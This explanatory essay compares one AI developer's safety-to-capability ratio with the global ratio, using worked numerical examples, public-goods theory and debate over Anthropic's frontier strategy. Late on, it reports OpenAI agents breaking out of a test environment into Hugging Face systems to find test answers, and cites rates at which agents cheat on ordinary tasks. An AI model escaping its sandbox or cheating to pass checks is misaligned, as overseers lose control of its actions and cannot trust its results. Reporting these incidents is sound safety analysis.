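# Whose safety-to-capability ratio matters: one AI developer's or the whole world's

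## Safety, capability and the two ratios

The safety-to-capability ratio is an informal measure that compares how well people can keep AI systems from doing harm with how much those systems can do. It can describe one AI developer or all developers together, and the two ratios can move in opposite directions. For example, a developer's own ratio may rise while the overall ratio falls because competitors adopt its advances without its precautions, or speed up because it has pulled ahead. People who want AI development to go safely disagree about which ratio a developer should try to raise.

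### What the two words mean

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capability as what a system can do and how well it does it under given conditions. It defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. In casual use, alignment often means safety, but the report's glossary defines it more narrowly as a system's tendency to use its capabilities as people intend. A model that follows its user's intentions perfectly can still be unsafe if the user wants a weapon.

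Safety and capability are hard to separate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with GPT-5, a much later one. GPT-5 is more coherent and has far more knowledge, but it may be less safe because it could help someone design a weapon, which GPT-2 could not do. A system too weak to do damage needs few safeguards, but as capability grows, protection has to grow too just to keep people as safe as they were.

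Capability and safety also require different evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that one good demonstration shows a model can do something, whereas showing safety requires grounds for believing that harmful behaviour will stay absent even when users or unfamiliar conditions push for it. For judging safety, the 0.1 percent of test cases a model fails are therefore more informative than the 99.9 percent it passes. As a result, capability gains are often obvious immediately, while safety gains take longer to establish.

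Inside an AI company, capability research, safety research and serving paying customers all draw on the same supply of chips. The economist Li Gan distinguishes the two kinds of research in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Capability research means training stronger models and looking for better methods. Safety research means making models less likely to cause harm, by aligning them with their developers' goals, working out what happens inside them, and testing them.

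### Why people compare the two rates

The pace of capability would matter much less if protection always arrived in time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the time between one consequential capability change and the next with the time people need to assess a change and put an adequate response in place. If new capabilities reach users every three months and an adequate response takes five months, responses run late. The danger does not necessarily grow, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or a company may hold back a release until its controls are ready. The gap between capability and control widens when capability grows faster than control.

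One answer is to slow down. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) reports that the leading AI companies themselves commonly argue for gaining time to build protective measures. But delay alone does little good. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a given model in use, which accumulates month by month, from the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties are still unknown. If a company spreads the same advance over more months, the danger from moving to a stronger model stays the same, and the danger from use has longer to accumulate. The delay helps only if the extra months are used for safety research.

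Gan quantifies this in a scenario whose inputs come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating software engineering to beating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. By the end, a model without protection would carry a monthly risk of catastrophe about 57 times a limit set close to 1 percent. Safety research would have to halve that risk nearly six times to get it under the limit. Even if every chip were used for safety, that would take at least 17.2 months, almost as long as the 18 months of capability progress. The company in the scenario normally gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety and half to capability research. The inputs are guesses, and a different guess about how productive safety research is would change the answer a great deal. The scenario still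 shows why people worry more about the relative rate than about the speed of either kind of work.

### Differential technological development

Before today's AI companies existed, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a general version of this comparison for dangerous technologies of every kind. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) starts from the pessimistic premise that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development. Bans get violated, and with something like a self-replicating nanomachine, one violation could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order.

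Bostrom calls using that influence well *differential technological development*. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, it would mean promoting vaccines and antiviral drugs while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it would mean having defensive systems in place before many independent powers have offensive ones, because a secret is very hard to take back once many parties share it.

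Two of his asides anticipate the dispute over ratios. He remarks that how much "we" can affect depends on how "we" is defined. He also says that an advance that helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security, except that when a responsible country makes it, it is useful to the extent that it extends that country's lead over potential enemies. The case for a careful AI company staying ahead is close to this argument, with the company in place of the country. The same condition applies, since an advance does little to extend the company's lead if rivals acquire it soon afterwards.

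The idea is awkward to apply to AI because the same general-purpose model may supply both the hazard and the defence. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a working note from the research organisation Forethought, addresses this by treating AI capabilities differently. It would restrict AI that can automate AI research, permit uses such as cancer screening, and actively encourage AI for forecasting, policy analysis and negotiating agreements. If capabilities can be sorted this way, "capability" is too coarse a category, because a developer that improved only its models' forecasting would look more capable and might well be reducing risk. The note acknowledges that outsiders might retrain a permitted model into a prohibited one, which is a serious difficulty for any scheme that counts some capabilities as harmless.

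### The safety-capabilities ratio

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) turned Bostrom's general idea into advice for people who write AI safety papers. They worry that well-meant safety work can backfire by making models more intelligent. Greater intelligence may help a model avoid mistakes, but it may also make the model more destructive or more useful to someone malicious.

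Hendrycks and Mazeika's diagram plots three models by a safety metric and by general capability, which covers things like accuracy, reasoning and decision-making on typical tasks. Model A is the researcher's starting point. Models B and C both score better than A on the safety metric, but only C is also more capable than A. They regard B as the clearer improvement and C's effect on overall safety as uncertain. They call C's extra capability a *capabilities externality*, a gain in general capability that comes as a side effect of safety work.

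Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of truthfulness, a safety goal that researchers can pursue by making a model more accurate, better calibrated (its confidence matches how often it is right) or more honest (it asserts only what it holds to be true). Accuracy is a general capability, so a project that raises truthfulness mainly through accuracy has built something like model C. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to concentrate on calibration and honesty instead.

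Hendrycks and Mazeika generally recommend that safety researchers improve the balance between safety and general capabilities or, "so to speak", a *safety-capabilities ratio*. A stricter version of the recommendation is to avoid capabilities externalities altogether. In practice, a researcher measures a new method on both the safety goal and standard capability tests to find out whether it improves safety by more than ordinary progress would have. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with anomaly detection, the ability to notice unfamiliar inputs. Among ordinary image-recognition models, the more accurate ones also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, so a lab that only builds a more accurate model still gains some of this safety property. Other methods improve the ratio because they make detection better without adding much accuracy.

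Later work suggests that the second measurement is worth making. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined many safety benchmarks and found that scores on a good number of them rise with general capability, so a higher safety score alone is weak evidence that any ratio has improved. A company could train a larger model, get higher safety scores, and advertise them as safety progress. It is difficult to predict which benchmarks have this problem, so the paper recommends reporting each new benchmark's correlation with capability.

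Some invented numbers illustrate the diagram. Model A has ten units of safety and ten of capability, so its ratio is 1. Model B has twelve of safety and ten of capability, so its ratio is 1.2. Model C has twelve of each, so its ratio is also 1. The *incremental ratio* of a piece of work is the safety it adds divided by the capability it adds. The step from A to C adds two units of each, so its incremental ratio is 1.

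Neither safety nor capability has an agreed unit. Yu and colleagues found that 79 percent of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed reduce safety to pass or fail, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard. The ratio is a way to reason about the direction of change, and any figures given for it are illustrations.

The ratio has limits even as a way of reasoning. A developer can raise its ratio by adding safety or by holding back capability, and the ratio doesn't distinguish between the two, although they affect the developer's competitive position very differently. The ratio can also stay constant while danger grows. If safety rises from five to ten while capability rises from ten to twenty, the ratio stays at one half but the gap doubles. This matters if harm depends on the gap rather than the ratio, and nobody knows which it depends on.

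### One developer or all of them

Hendrycks and Mazeika do not say whose ratio should improve. They write about "our overall safety" and want researchers to demonstrate a reduction in total risk, which suggests the whole world's. But the measurements they ask for concern one method and the models it changes. They also assume that other people advance general capability and that safety researchers use it once it exists. That describes a university group reasonably well. A company that trains the most capable models does both kinds of work, and its capability gains may reach other companies without the accompanying safety work. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention, with scepticism, organisations that want to race ahead for the sake of safety, but they do not distinguish one developer's ratio from the world's.

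The *developer's ratio* is one developer's level of safety divided by its own level of capability. The *global ratio* is the total safety of all developers divided by their total capability. If S₁ and C₁ are the safety and capability of developer 1, its ratio is S₁/C₁, and the global ratio is (S₁ + S₂ + …)/(C₁ + C₂ + …). The two ratios would be identical if the world had only one developer. When there are several, a change at one can alter what the others build, and a developer that looks only at its own safety and capability will miss that effect.

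The companies that matter most for both ratios are those developing *frontier* AI, the most capable systems at a given time, whether released or not. Because the frontier moves as the technology advances, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. In December 2026 the main frontier developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three are American, and according to the research group Epoch AI, so is every frontier model since 2023.

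Other developers follow months behind. Many of them release *open-weight* models, whose learned parameters anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the publicly available models as of 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days. These lags are measured against released models. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the true lags longer.

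There are three competing views on what a safety-minded developer should do. On the first, it should improve its own ratio while working at the frontier. On the second, only the global ratio matters, so a developer is responsible for what its advances cause elsewhere. On the third, a developer's safeguards should depend on what its competitors are doing. Much of the disagreement is about four factual questions: how capability gains spread from one developer to others, how far safety practices spread with them, how competitors react to a rival's lead or restraint, and what changes when a developer keeps a capability gain to itself.

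## How one developer's ratio can rise while the world's falls

Suppose there are six AI developers. Developer A is the most careful and the most capable, with 6 units of safety and 10 of capability. Each of its five rivals has 2 units of safety and 8 of capability. A's ratio is therefore 0.60, and each rival's is 0.25. Together the six have 16 units of safety and 50 of capability, so the global ratio is 0.32.

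Developer A then improves its models, adding 1.5 units of safety and 2 of capability. Its own ratio rises to 7.5/12, or 0.625. If its rivals copy nothing and carry on as before, the global totals become 17.5 units of safety and 52 of capability, and the global ratio also rises, to 0.337.

Now suppose that A's advances leak, and that capability leaks more easily than safety. Each rival picks up 80 percent of A's capability gain and 10 percent of its safety gain, which is 1.6 units of capability and 0.15 of safety. Total safety becomes 18.25 and total capability 60, so the global ratio falls to 0.304. Each rival has slightly more safety, but its capability has grown much faster, so its ratio has dropped from 0.25 to 0.224.

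The global ratio can also fall when nothing leaks. The people running rival companies may see A pulling ahead and move staff and chips from safety to capability. If each rival adds 1 unit of capability and cuts 0.2 units of safety, the totals are 16.5 units of safety and 57 of capability, and the global ratio falls to 0.289. Either change alone would also lower the ratio, to 0.307 with only the extra capability and to 0.317 with only the safety cuts. If each rival instead added 1 unit of capability and 0.2 units of safety, the global ratio would end at 0.325, slightly above where it started.

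A's own ratio is 0.625 in all of these cases, so A cannot tell from its own figures which one it is in.

### The break-even condition

How much of A's safety work must spread for the global ratio to rise? Let S and C be the total safety and total capability before A's advance. A change that adds capability raises S/C only if its incremental ratio, the safety added divided by the capability added, is greater than S/C. Similarly, a new exam mark raises a student's average only if it is above the average so far.

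A itself adds ΔS of safety and ΔC of capability. If it has n rivals, and each adopts a share s of the safety gain and a share d of the capability gain, the rivals together add snΔS and dnΔC. The global ratio therefore rises only if

ΔS(1 + sn) / [ΔC(1 + dn)] > S/C

With the leakage assumed above, the left side is (1.5 × 1.5)/(2 × 5), or 0.225, well below 0.32. For the global ratio to rise, s has to exceed about 10 percent if half of the capability gain spreads, about 23 percent if 80 percent spreads, and about 31 percent if all of it spreads. If less than about 27 percent of the capability gain spreads, the global ratio rises even if the rivals adopt none of the safety work.

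The number of rivals also matters. Assume again that the starting ratio is 0.32 and that 80 percent of the capability gain spreads. With one rival, the global ratio rises even if the rival adopts no safety work, because A's own contribution is large enough to compensate. With two rivals, it rises only if s exceeds about 5 percent. This threshold increases toward 34 percent as rivals are added, because A's own models become a smaller part of the total and the outcome depends mostly on what the others copy.

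A could respond by doing more safety work for each unit of capability. With the original leakage, it would have to add about 2.13 units of safety instead of 1.5 to break even, which would bring its own ratio to about 0.68. So a developer that cares about the global ratio may need to improve its own by much more than it would otherwise expect. A could also guard its capability gains better, or help its rivals adopt its safety work.

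Sharing safety work can also spread capability, a problem that Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox" in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Their example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which may improve oversight but also make riskier applications possible. A developer that publishes such work raises both s and d. Blomquist and colleagues think some safety work, such as testing protocols, incident response plans, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful content, is easier to separate from capability than alignment research or work on reliability. If they are right, A can share its testing protocols with little risk to the global ratio but should think harder before publishing a method that makes models more reliable.

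The formula treats all rivals alike, but real rivals differ. A company just behind A may be able to use nearly all of an advance, while a company with far fewer chips can use little of it. The calculation still works with the sums of the rivals' individual shares in place of sn and dn.

### When nothing spreads and nobody reacts

Leakage and reaction are the only ways in which an improvement to A's own ratio can lower the global one, as long as A starts at or above the global ratio and adds capability. To prove this, suppose that nothing spreads and nobody reacts. A's own ratio follows the same rule as the exam average, so it rises only if ΔS/ΔC is greater than A's old ratio, S₁/C₁. But S₁/C₁ is at least as high as S/C. Therefore

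ΔS/ΔC > S₁/C₁ ≥ S/C

and the global ratio must rise.

This result applies to a *private gain*, a capability advance that its developer neither publishes nor releases for general use. If a private gain raises the ratio of a developer that was already at or above the global ratio, secrecy by itself does not lower the global ratio. Such a developer's own ratio can even fall somewhat without lowering the global one. If A had added only 1 unit of safety along with its 2 units of capability, its own ratio would have fallen to 0.583, but the global ratio would still have risen to 0.327.

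A developer that starts below the global ratio can raise its own ratio while lowering the world's. Suppose developer A has 2 units of safety and 10 of capability, and all the others together have 20 and 40. The global ratio is 22/50, or 0.44. If A grows to 5 units of safety and 20 of capability while the others stay the same, its own ratio rises from 0.20 to 0.25, but the global ratio falls to 25/60, or about 0.417.

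The global ratio falls because it is an average of the developers' ratios, weighted by capability. A's ratio has improved but is still lower than that of the rest, and A's share of the world's capability has grown from a fifth to a third. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined. A careless developer therefore cannot defend rapid growth by pointing out that its ratio is improving. Developers that consider themselves careful also have no reliable way to check that they are above the global ratio, because there are no agreed units.

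The requirement that A adds capability matters too. If A closed down in the first example, the five remaining rivals would have 10 units of safety and 40 of capability, so the global ratio would drop from 0.32 to 0.25. By this measure the world would be worse off, although its most capable systems would no longer exist. Anyone who worries mainly about the most capable system will want a different measure.

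### Other global measures

The case for using totals is strongest when danger grows with the overall amount of risky activity. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, modelled the danger of a civilisation-ending catastrophe this way. The paper points out that climate risk depends on total emissions and the risk of nuclear winter on the total number of weapons, and that in neither case does the amount per person matter. In the model, the hazard rate (the risk of catastrophe at a given time) is

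hazard = constant × (total consumption)^ε / (total safety)^β

Consumption plays the same role as capability in the six-developer example, because it brings dangerous technologies. The exponent ε describes how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and β describes how strongly safety lowers it.

The hazard depends on the ratio alone only if the two exponents are equal, which Aschenbrenner calls a knife-edge case. If ε is larger than β, doubling both consumption and safety makes an economy more dangerous. When the six developers' totals are put into the same formula, the hazard rises if ε is more than about 2.3 times β, even when nothing leaks and the global ratio improves. If ε is less than about 0.7 times β, the hazard falls even with the leakage described above. So the global ratio may be misleading about whether the hazard is rising or falling if the exponents differ enough, and nobody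 knows the right exponents for AI.

*Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of the model, calls the hazard equation a "vast simplification" but allows that it may turn out to be roughly right. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) raise a different difficulty in a later paper with the same title as the original, *Existential Risk and Growth*. They argue that if some risky technology already exists, faster technological development can reduce the risk people face over the whole period, partly by bringing protective technologies sooner. A ratio measured at a single moment doesn't include this effect. An advance might lower the global ratio this year and still be worthwhile if it greatly shortens the wait for better safeguards.

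There are at least three alternatives to dividing total safety by total capability. One is the ratio of the weakest developer, meaning the one with the lowest ratio. Another is the ratio of the leader, the developer with the most capable systems. It is also possible to divide the safety knowledge that all developers share by the highest capability that any of them has. For this last measure, assume that shared knowledge starts at 2 units, the level that every developer in the example has, and that knowledge remains available when a company stops applying it. The four measures then give these results:

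| Measure | Before A's advance | Nothing spreads | Gains leak | Rivals react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total safety / total capability | 0.320 | 0.337 | 0.304 | 0.289 |
| Weakest developer's ratio | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.224 | 0.200 |
| Leader's ratio | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Shared safety knowledge / highest capability | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.167 |

When nothing spreads, A's advance improves two of these measures, leaves another unchanged, and worsens the last. The last measure falls because shared safety knowledge stays at 2 units while the highest capability rises from 10 to 12. The same happens whenever a developer raises the highest capability and keeps both the gain and the safety lessons private. To keep the measure at 0.200, A would have to make 0.4 units, a little over a quarter, of its new safety work common knowledge. Leakage improves this measure here because some safety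 knowledge spreads and no rival overtakes A.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, use a measure closely related to this last one. They model two firms that choose how fast to develop their capabilities, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate that neither firm controls. The threshold could represent the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared. Disaster is impossible while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the risk depends on how far that firm is past the threshold, and both firms lose all future profits if disaster strikes. The trailing firm adds no risk until it takes the lead. If the leading firm pauses above the threshold, the risk continues until the threshold catches up.

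Fudenberg and Koh subtract safety from capability instead of dividing one by the other. With the invented numbers, the gap grows from 8 to 10 when A keeps everything to itself and to 9.85 when its gains leak, so the direction is the same as in the table. They also assume that capability gains a firm keeps private for a time create neither profit nor risk until the firm deploys them.

That assumption looks too generous after an incident in July 2026. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian technology news site, reports that OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. For this kind of danger, any measure of the highest capability in the world should include models still in testing.

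Real developers differ enough on at least one aspect of safety for the choice of measure to matter. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. According to InternetUA, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, while SpaceX's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. An average across these models would hide these differences. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0 percent of runs, so even a single developer's ratio can cover products that behave very differently.

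### Weakest-link, best-shot and summation goods

Economists have long studied a similar choice of measure for *public goods*, which everyone can use without leaving less for others. They traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what individuals contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. The amount equals the smallest contribution for a weakest-link good and the largest for a best-shot good.

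Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city's walls to illustrate three ways that individual efforts can determine overall safety. A wall's strength may depend on the builders' combined work. If attackers can climb over at the lowest point, only the height at that point matters. If the city has several walls, only the highest one may matter.

Dividing total safety by total capability is a reasonable choice for harms that build up gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a single decisive catastrophe with an accumulation of smaller harms that eventually passes a critical threshold. If AI systems from many companies each do a little damage to institutions or public trust, then every developer's capability and safeguards count. The spread of capability to five rivals is then serious even if none of them catches up with A.

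For harms that a single developer can cause, the lowest ratio among developers makes more sense as a measure. If one company's model will help a customer build a biological weapon, the other five companies' refusals do little good. Anthropic similarly warns in its Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 that if careful developers pause and others do not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". But the measure should leave out developers whose models fall below a minimum level of capability. Otherwise, a small company with no safeguards and a model too weak to help anyone build a weapon would have the lowest ratio in the world without being the main danger.

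The leader's ratio matters most if the first sufficiently capable system brings about a decisive event. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper from the University of Chicago, models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. In a race like this, the winner's balance between speed and safety matters most. Rivals still affect the result, because in the model, dividing the same total resources among more firms moves more of those resources into speed. Today's leader also may not be the eventual winner. Hendrycks and Mazeika call it "highly dubious" that anyone can reliably sustain a large advantage over the whole field.

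Shared safety knowledge is closest to a best-shot good, since one developer's discovery can be enough for everyone. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of a fundamental advance in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended. But other developers have to learn about the discovery before it protects anyone from their models, so a safety breakthrough that A keeps private raises A's own ratio but doesn't improve the last measure in the table.

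The type of good also affects people's incentive to provide it. Hirshleifer found that people undersupply best-shot goods more severely than ordinary summation goods, and weakest-link goods less severely. If one good discovery is enough, each person can hope that someone else will make it, but anyone who skimps on a weakest-link good lowers the amount that everyone gets, including themselves. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and their experiments, in which people contributed in sequence, strongly confirmed it.

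Varian shows that the level of a weakest-link good depends on whoever gains least from it relative to the cost. A developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated would therefore set the level of safety for everyone, and the others would gain nothing by exceeding it. When participants have different costs, adding more of them also tends to make a weakest-link system less reliable, because the least willing member of a larger group is likely to be even less willing. When safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, adding participants tends to make the system more reliable, because a newcomer may be able to provide safety at a lower cost. Another AI company could therefore improve or reduce safety, depending on the kind of harm.

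Cornes (2007) treats weakest-link and best-shot goods as the extremes of a range that also includes "weaker link" and "better shot" cases. Many real harms fall between the extremes. Theft of model weights might be a weaker-link problem, because the worst-protected company matters most but good security at other companies still limits how much a thief can take.

If danger depends on the highest capability anywhere, restraint on capability is a weakest-link good, because the least restrained developer determines how high that capability goes. If A had stayed at 10 units of capability instead of advancing to 12, any one of its five rivals could have undone the effect by reaching 12, probably with much less safety than A would have had. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), a book on global public goods, has a separate chapter on mutual restraint, or agreeing what states ought not to do.

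## The view that a safety-focused developer should improve its own ratio at the frontier

Anthropic warns that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history but builds it anyway. Askell and Carlsmith call this "a calculated bet" in *Claude's Constitution*, the January 2026 document that describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. They write that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. Commercial success is part of the plan because it lets Anthropic do research on frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms.

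Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) made much the same case three years earlier, with more about research and less about commerce. Anthropic acknowledged that safety research should not hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, but warned that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It aimed to "differentially accelerate" safety work, a phrase close to Bostrom's.

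Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in January 2025, defends the bet at length in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview from July 2025. He would like the whole industry to slow down, but he thinks the world would be worse off if safety-minded people left the industry. Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who helped write the constitution, reaches a similar conclusion with more doubt. He compared the AI industry with and without Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) and felt worse about the version without it. He added that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. The world without Anthropic looks better if many of them would be doing safety research at other companies or in government.

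All of these people judge Anthropic by its effect on the world, though none of them talks about ratios. In effect, they are making a claim about the global ratio and treating the developer's own ratio as a means of improving it. They all work for Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to its president, has a large financial stake in it, and says he is not a neutral party. Their case depends on several premises, and some could be true even if others are false.

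### Whether the frontier would have advanced anyway

Carlsmith does not think that the medical, economic and other direct benefits of advanced AI currently justify the danger of anyone building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks the only viable justifications rest on the possibility that someone else will build it instead. If he is right, the case for a safety-focused developer working at the frontier fails unless other developers would have advanced the frontier anyway.

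Karnofsky is confident that frontier AI development would continue without safety-focused developers. If Anthropic dropped out, he expects its rivals would be delighted, because they could recruit more easily and would be more likely to win. Even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expects "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down", because others would replace the investment and much of the talent. He accepts that the same withdrawal ten years earlier would have slowed progress more, but doubts that people would have used the extra time well.

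In the six-developer example, removing developer A lowers the global ratio from 0.32 to 0.25, but only if the five rivals would be the same without it. A's competition may have pushed them forward. If each rival would have had only 6 units of capability without A, instead of 8, the global ratio without A would be 10/30, or 0.33, and A's presence would have made the ratio slightly worse. The break-even point is 6.25 units, so A's presence lowers the global ratio if A is responsible for more than about 22 percent of its rivals' capability. If A has also raised each rival's safety from 1.5 units to 2, that threshold rises to about 41 percent.

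Nobody has measured the real percentage. In a 2023 online exchange, one critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought AI timelines forward by three to five months, mostly because competition led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier. The critic expected the effect to grow, since earlier products attract money and talent earlier. A defender of careful frontier companies replied that releasing a product some months early does not bring transformative AI forward by as much, because the leading companies already had enough money to work at nearly full speed. The defender added that a later ChatGPT would also have delayed the attention of policymakers.

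Another critic makes a much larger guess, that timelines would lengthen by five to ten years if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped. This critic thinks most other developers follow those three, and gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Many researchers had considered the idea, but the large investments came only after OpenAI showed that it worked. Even if the guess is right, it is about three companies stopping together, so it tells us little about the effect of one company stopping. Neither critic used a model to reach their number, and I would not put much weight on either estimate.

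Anthropic's history also complicates the premise that AI capabilities would advance anyway, because the progress expected in 2026 is partly a result of its people's earlier work. By Anthropic's own account, several of its founders worked out the scaling laws that predict how models improve with size, and the same team led the training of GPT-3. Carlsmith agrees that Anthropic's researchers have meaningfully accelerated capabilities in the past.

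The premise is also easier to believe of a company in third place than of the leader, and Anthropic now has the most capable public model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Todd considered whether Anthropic was driving a general speed-up. The company had released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and the stronger Mythos followed two months later. Todd thought it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an increase in computing power that Anthropic could not sustain.

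Some critics reject this kind of calculation altogether. They think it is wrong to race towards something that could kill everyone even if others are racing too, just as it is wrong to lie even if others lie, so a better ratio does not answer their objection. Carlsmith admits that his reply is only an intuition that at least some safety researchers at AI companies are acting rightly.

### Whether the race is a coordination problem

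Many people who worry about AI see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every developer would prefer that all of them slowed down, but each does better by going fast whatever the others do. On this view, a careful developer that races contributes to the problem.

Karnofsky thinks the picture is wrong because too many of the people running AI projects do not want to slow down. Some do not believe in the risks, and some may not mind them. He compares the situation to being in the wilderness with tigers, where someone who fights back has not betrayed an agreement with the tigers. Carlsmith makes a related point about the idea that a developer should follow whatever policy it wants everyone to follow, which is that one company's restraint is poor evidence that others will hold back when some of them say they will go ahead regardless.

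In a post, the research group AI Impacts objects by asking what stops Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei from agreeing to pause, since all four run AI companies and have called AI a huge danger. Karnofsky evidently reads Musk's warnings differently. He would be very surprised if Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people developing AI in China secretly wished to slow down.

Later evidence from OpenAI counts against Karnofsky's picture of rivals who would simply celebrate if Anthropic stopped. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as hoping for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". Pachocki believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. This evidence is limited, because Pachocki was expressing a hope rather than company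 policy, and a slowdown would need more companies than OpenAI.

If restraint by A led rivals to slow their capability growth too, it might improve the global ratio more than anything A could do by racing. Otherwise, A would mostly give up its share of the frontier. Askell and Carlsmith themselves write that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

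### Who builds the most dangerous systems first

Advocates of careful frontier companies often assume that whoever first builds the most dangerous systems will have an unusually large effect on what follows. On that assumption, the leader's ratio matters most. In the six-developer example, it would fall from 0.60 to 0.25 if a rival took A's place.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if a careful developer builds the first such system and 30 percent if a careless one does, and that nothing after the first system matters. A careful developer that enters the race with a one-in-four chance of being first would lower the overall risk from 30 percent to 26.25 percent. If its participation makes everyone hurry, that reduction could easily disappear.

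Competitors are only months behind, so a careful developer that finishes first should expect others to add risk with their own systems. Suppose its system carries a 15 percent risk, and a careless developer then builds one at an unchanged 30 percent risk. If the two risks are independent, the total is 40.5 percent, which is worse than if the careless developer had been alone. Coming first reduces the total only if it brings the later risk below about 18 percent.

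Karnofsky thinks that even a few months with AI at roughly human level could yield the equivalent of millions of person-years of work, including on alignment and on assessing risk. Several responsible companies might also use their systems to detect and counter dangerous ones elsewhere. This would be a large benefit, but it requires AI that people can trust to do the work. Carlsmith thinks that no developer, Anthropic included, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He still prefers Anthropic to its competitors, though he thinks it has a serious chance of playing an important role in human extinction or disempowerment.

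### Research that needs frontier models

Anthropic argued in 2023 for building large models mainly on the grounds that safety research needs them. Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will probably have to come from large models. Paid access to another company's model is not enough, because interpretability research and training experiments require control of the model itself.

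The growth of open-weight models has weakened the last point since 2023. Researchers can now inspect and retrain models only months behind the best public ones without building their own. Anthropic can still reply that a problem that first appears at the frontier will not yet exist in an older model, and that a few months may be most of the time available to solve it. The company also argued that research alone is not enough, because someone has to know how to put the results into working products quickly.

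A developer's research affects the global ratio according to how much it advances capabilities along with safety and how widely the results spread. Anthropic divides its research into capabilities work, which it generally does not publish, alignment science, and what it calls alignment capabilities. Alignment science, which includes interpretability, tests whether models are really safe. Alignment capabilities are methods for making models more helpful, honest and harmless, such as training them on human ratings of their answers. These methods often make a product more valuable, so they can have the capabilities externalities that Hendrycks and Mazeika warn about. Anthropic defends them as the foundation for later safety techniques and as a way to show other companies that alignment is commercially worthwhile. Both defences may be correct, but the second depends on the methods being commercially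 attractive, which is also why they may speed up the industry.

### Influence over rivals and governments

Karnofsky describes three ways a frontier company can reduce risk beyond its own products. It can reduce the burden of safety measures enough that other companies adopt them. It can attract good staff by being responsible, which pushes rivals to compete on responsibility. And it can publish how its models behave in testing and in use, which helps whatever its rivals decide.

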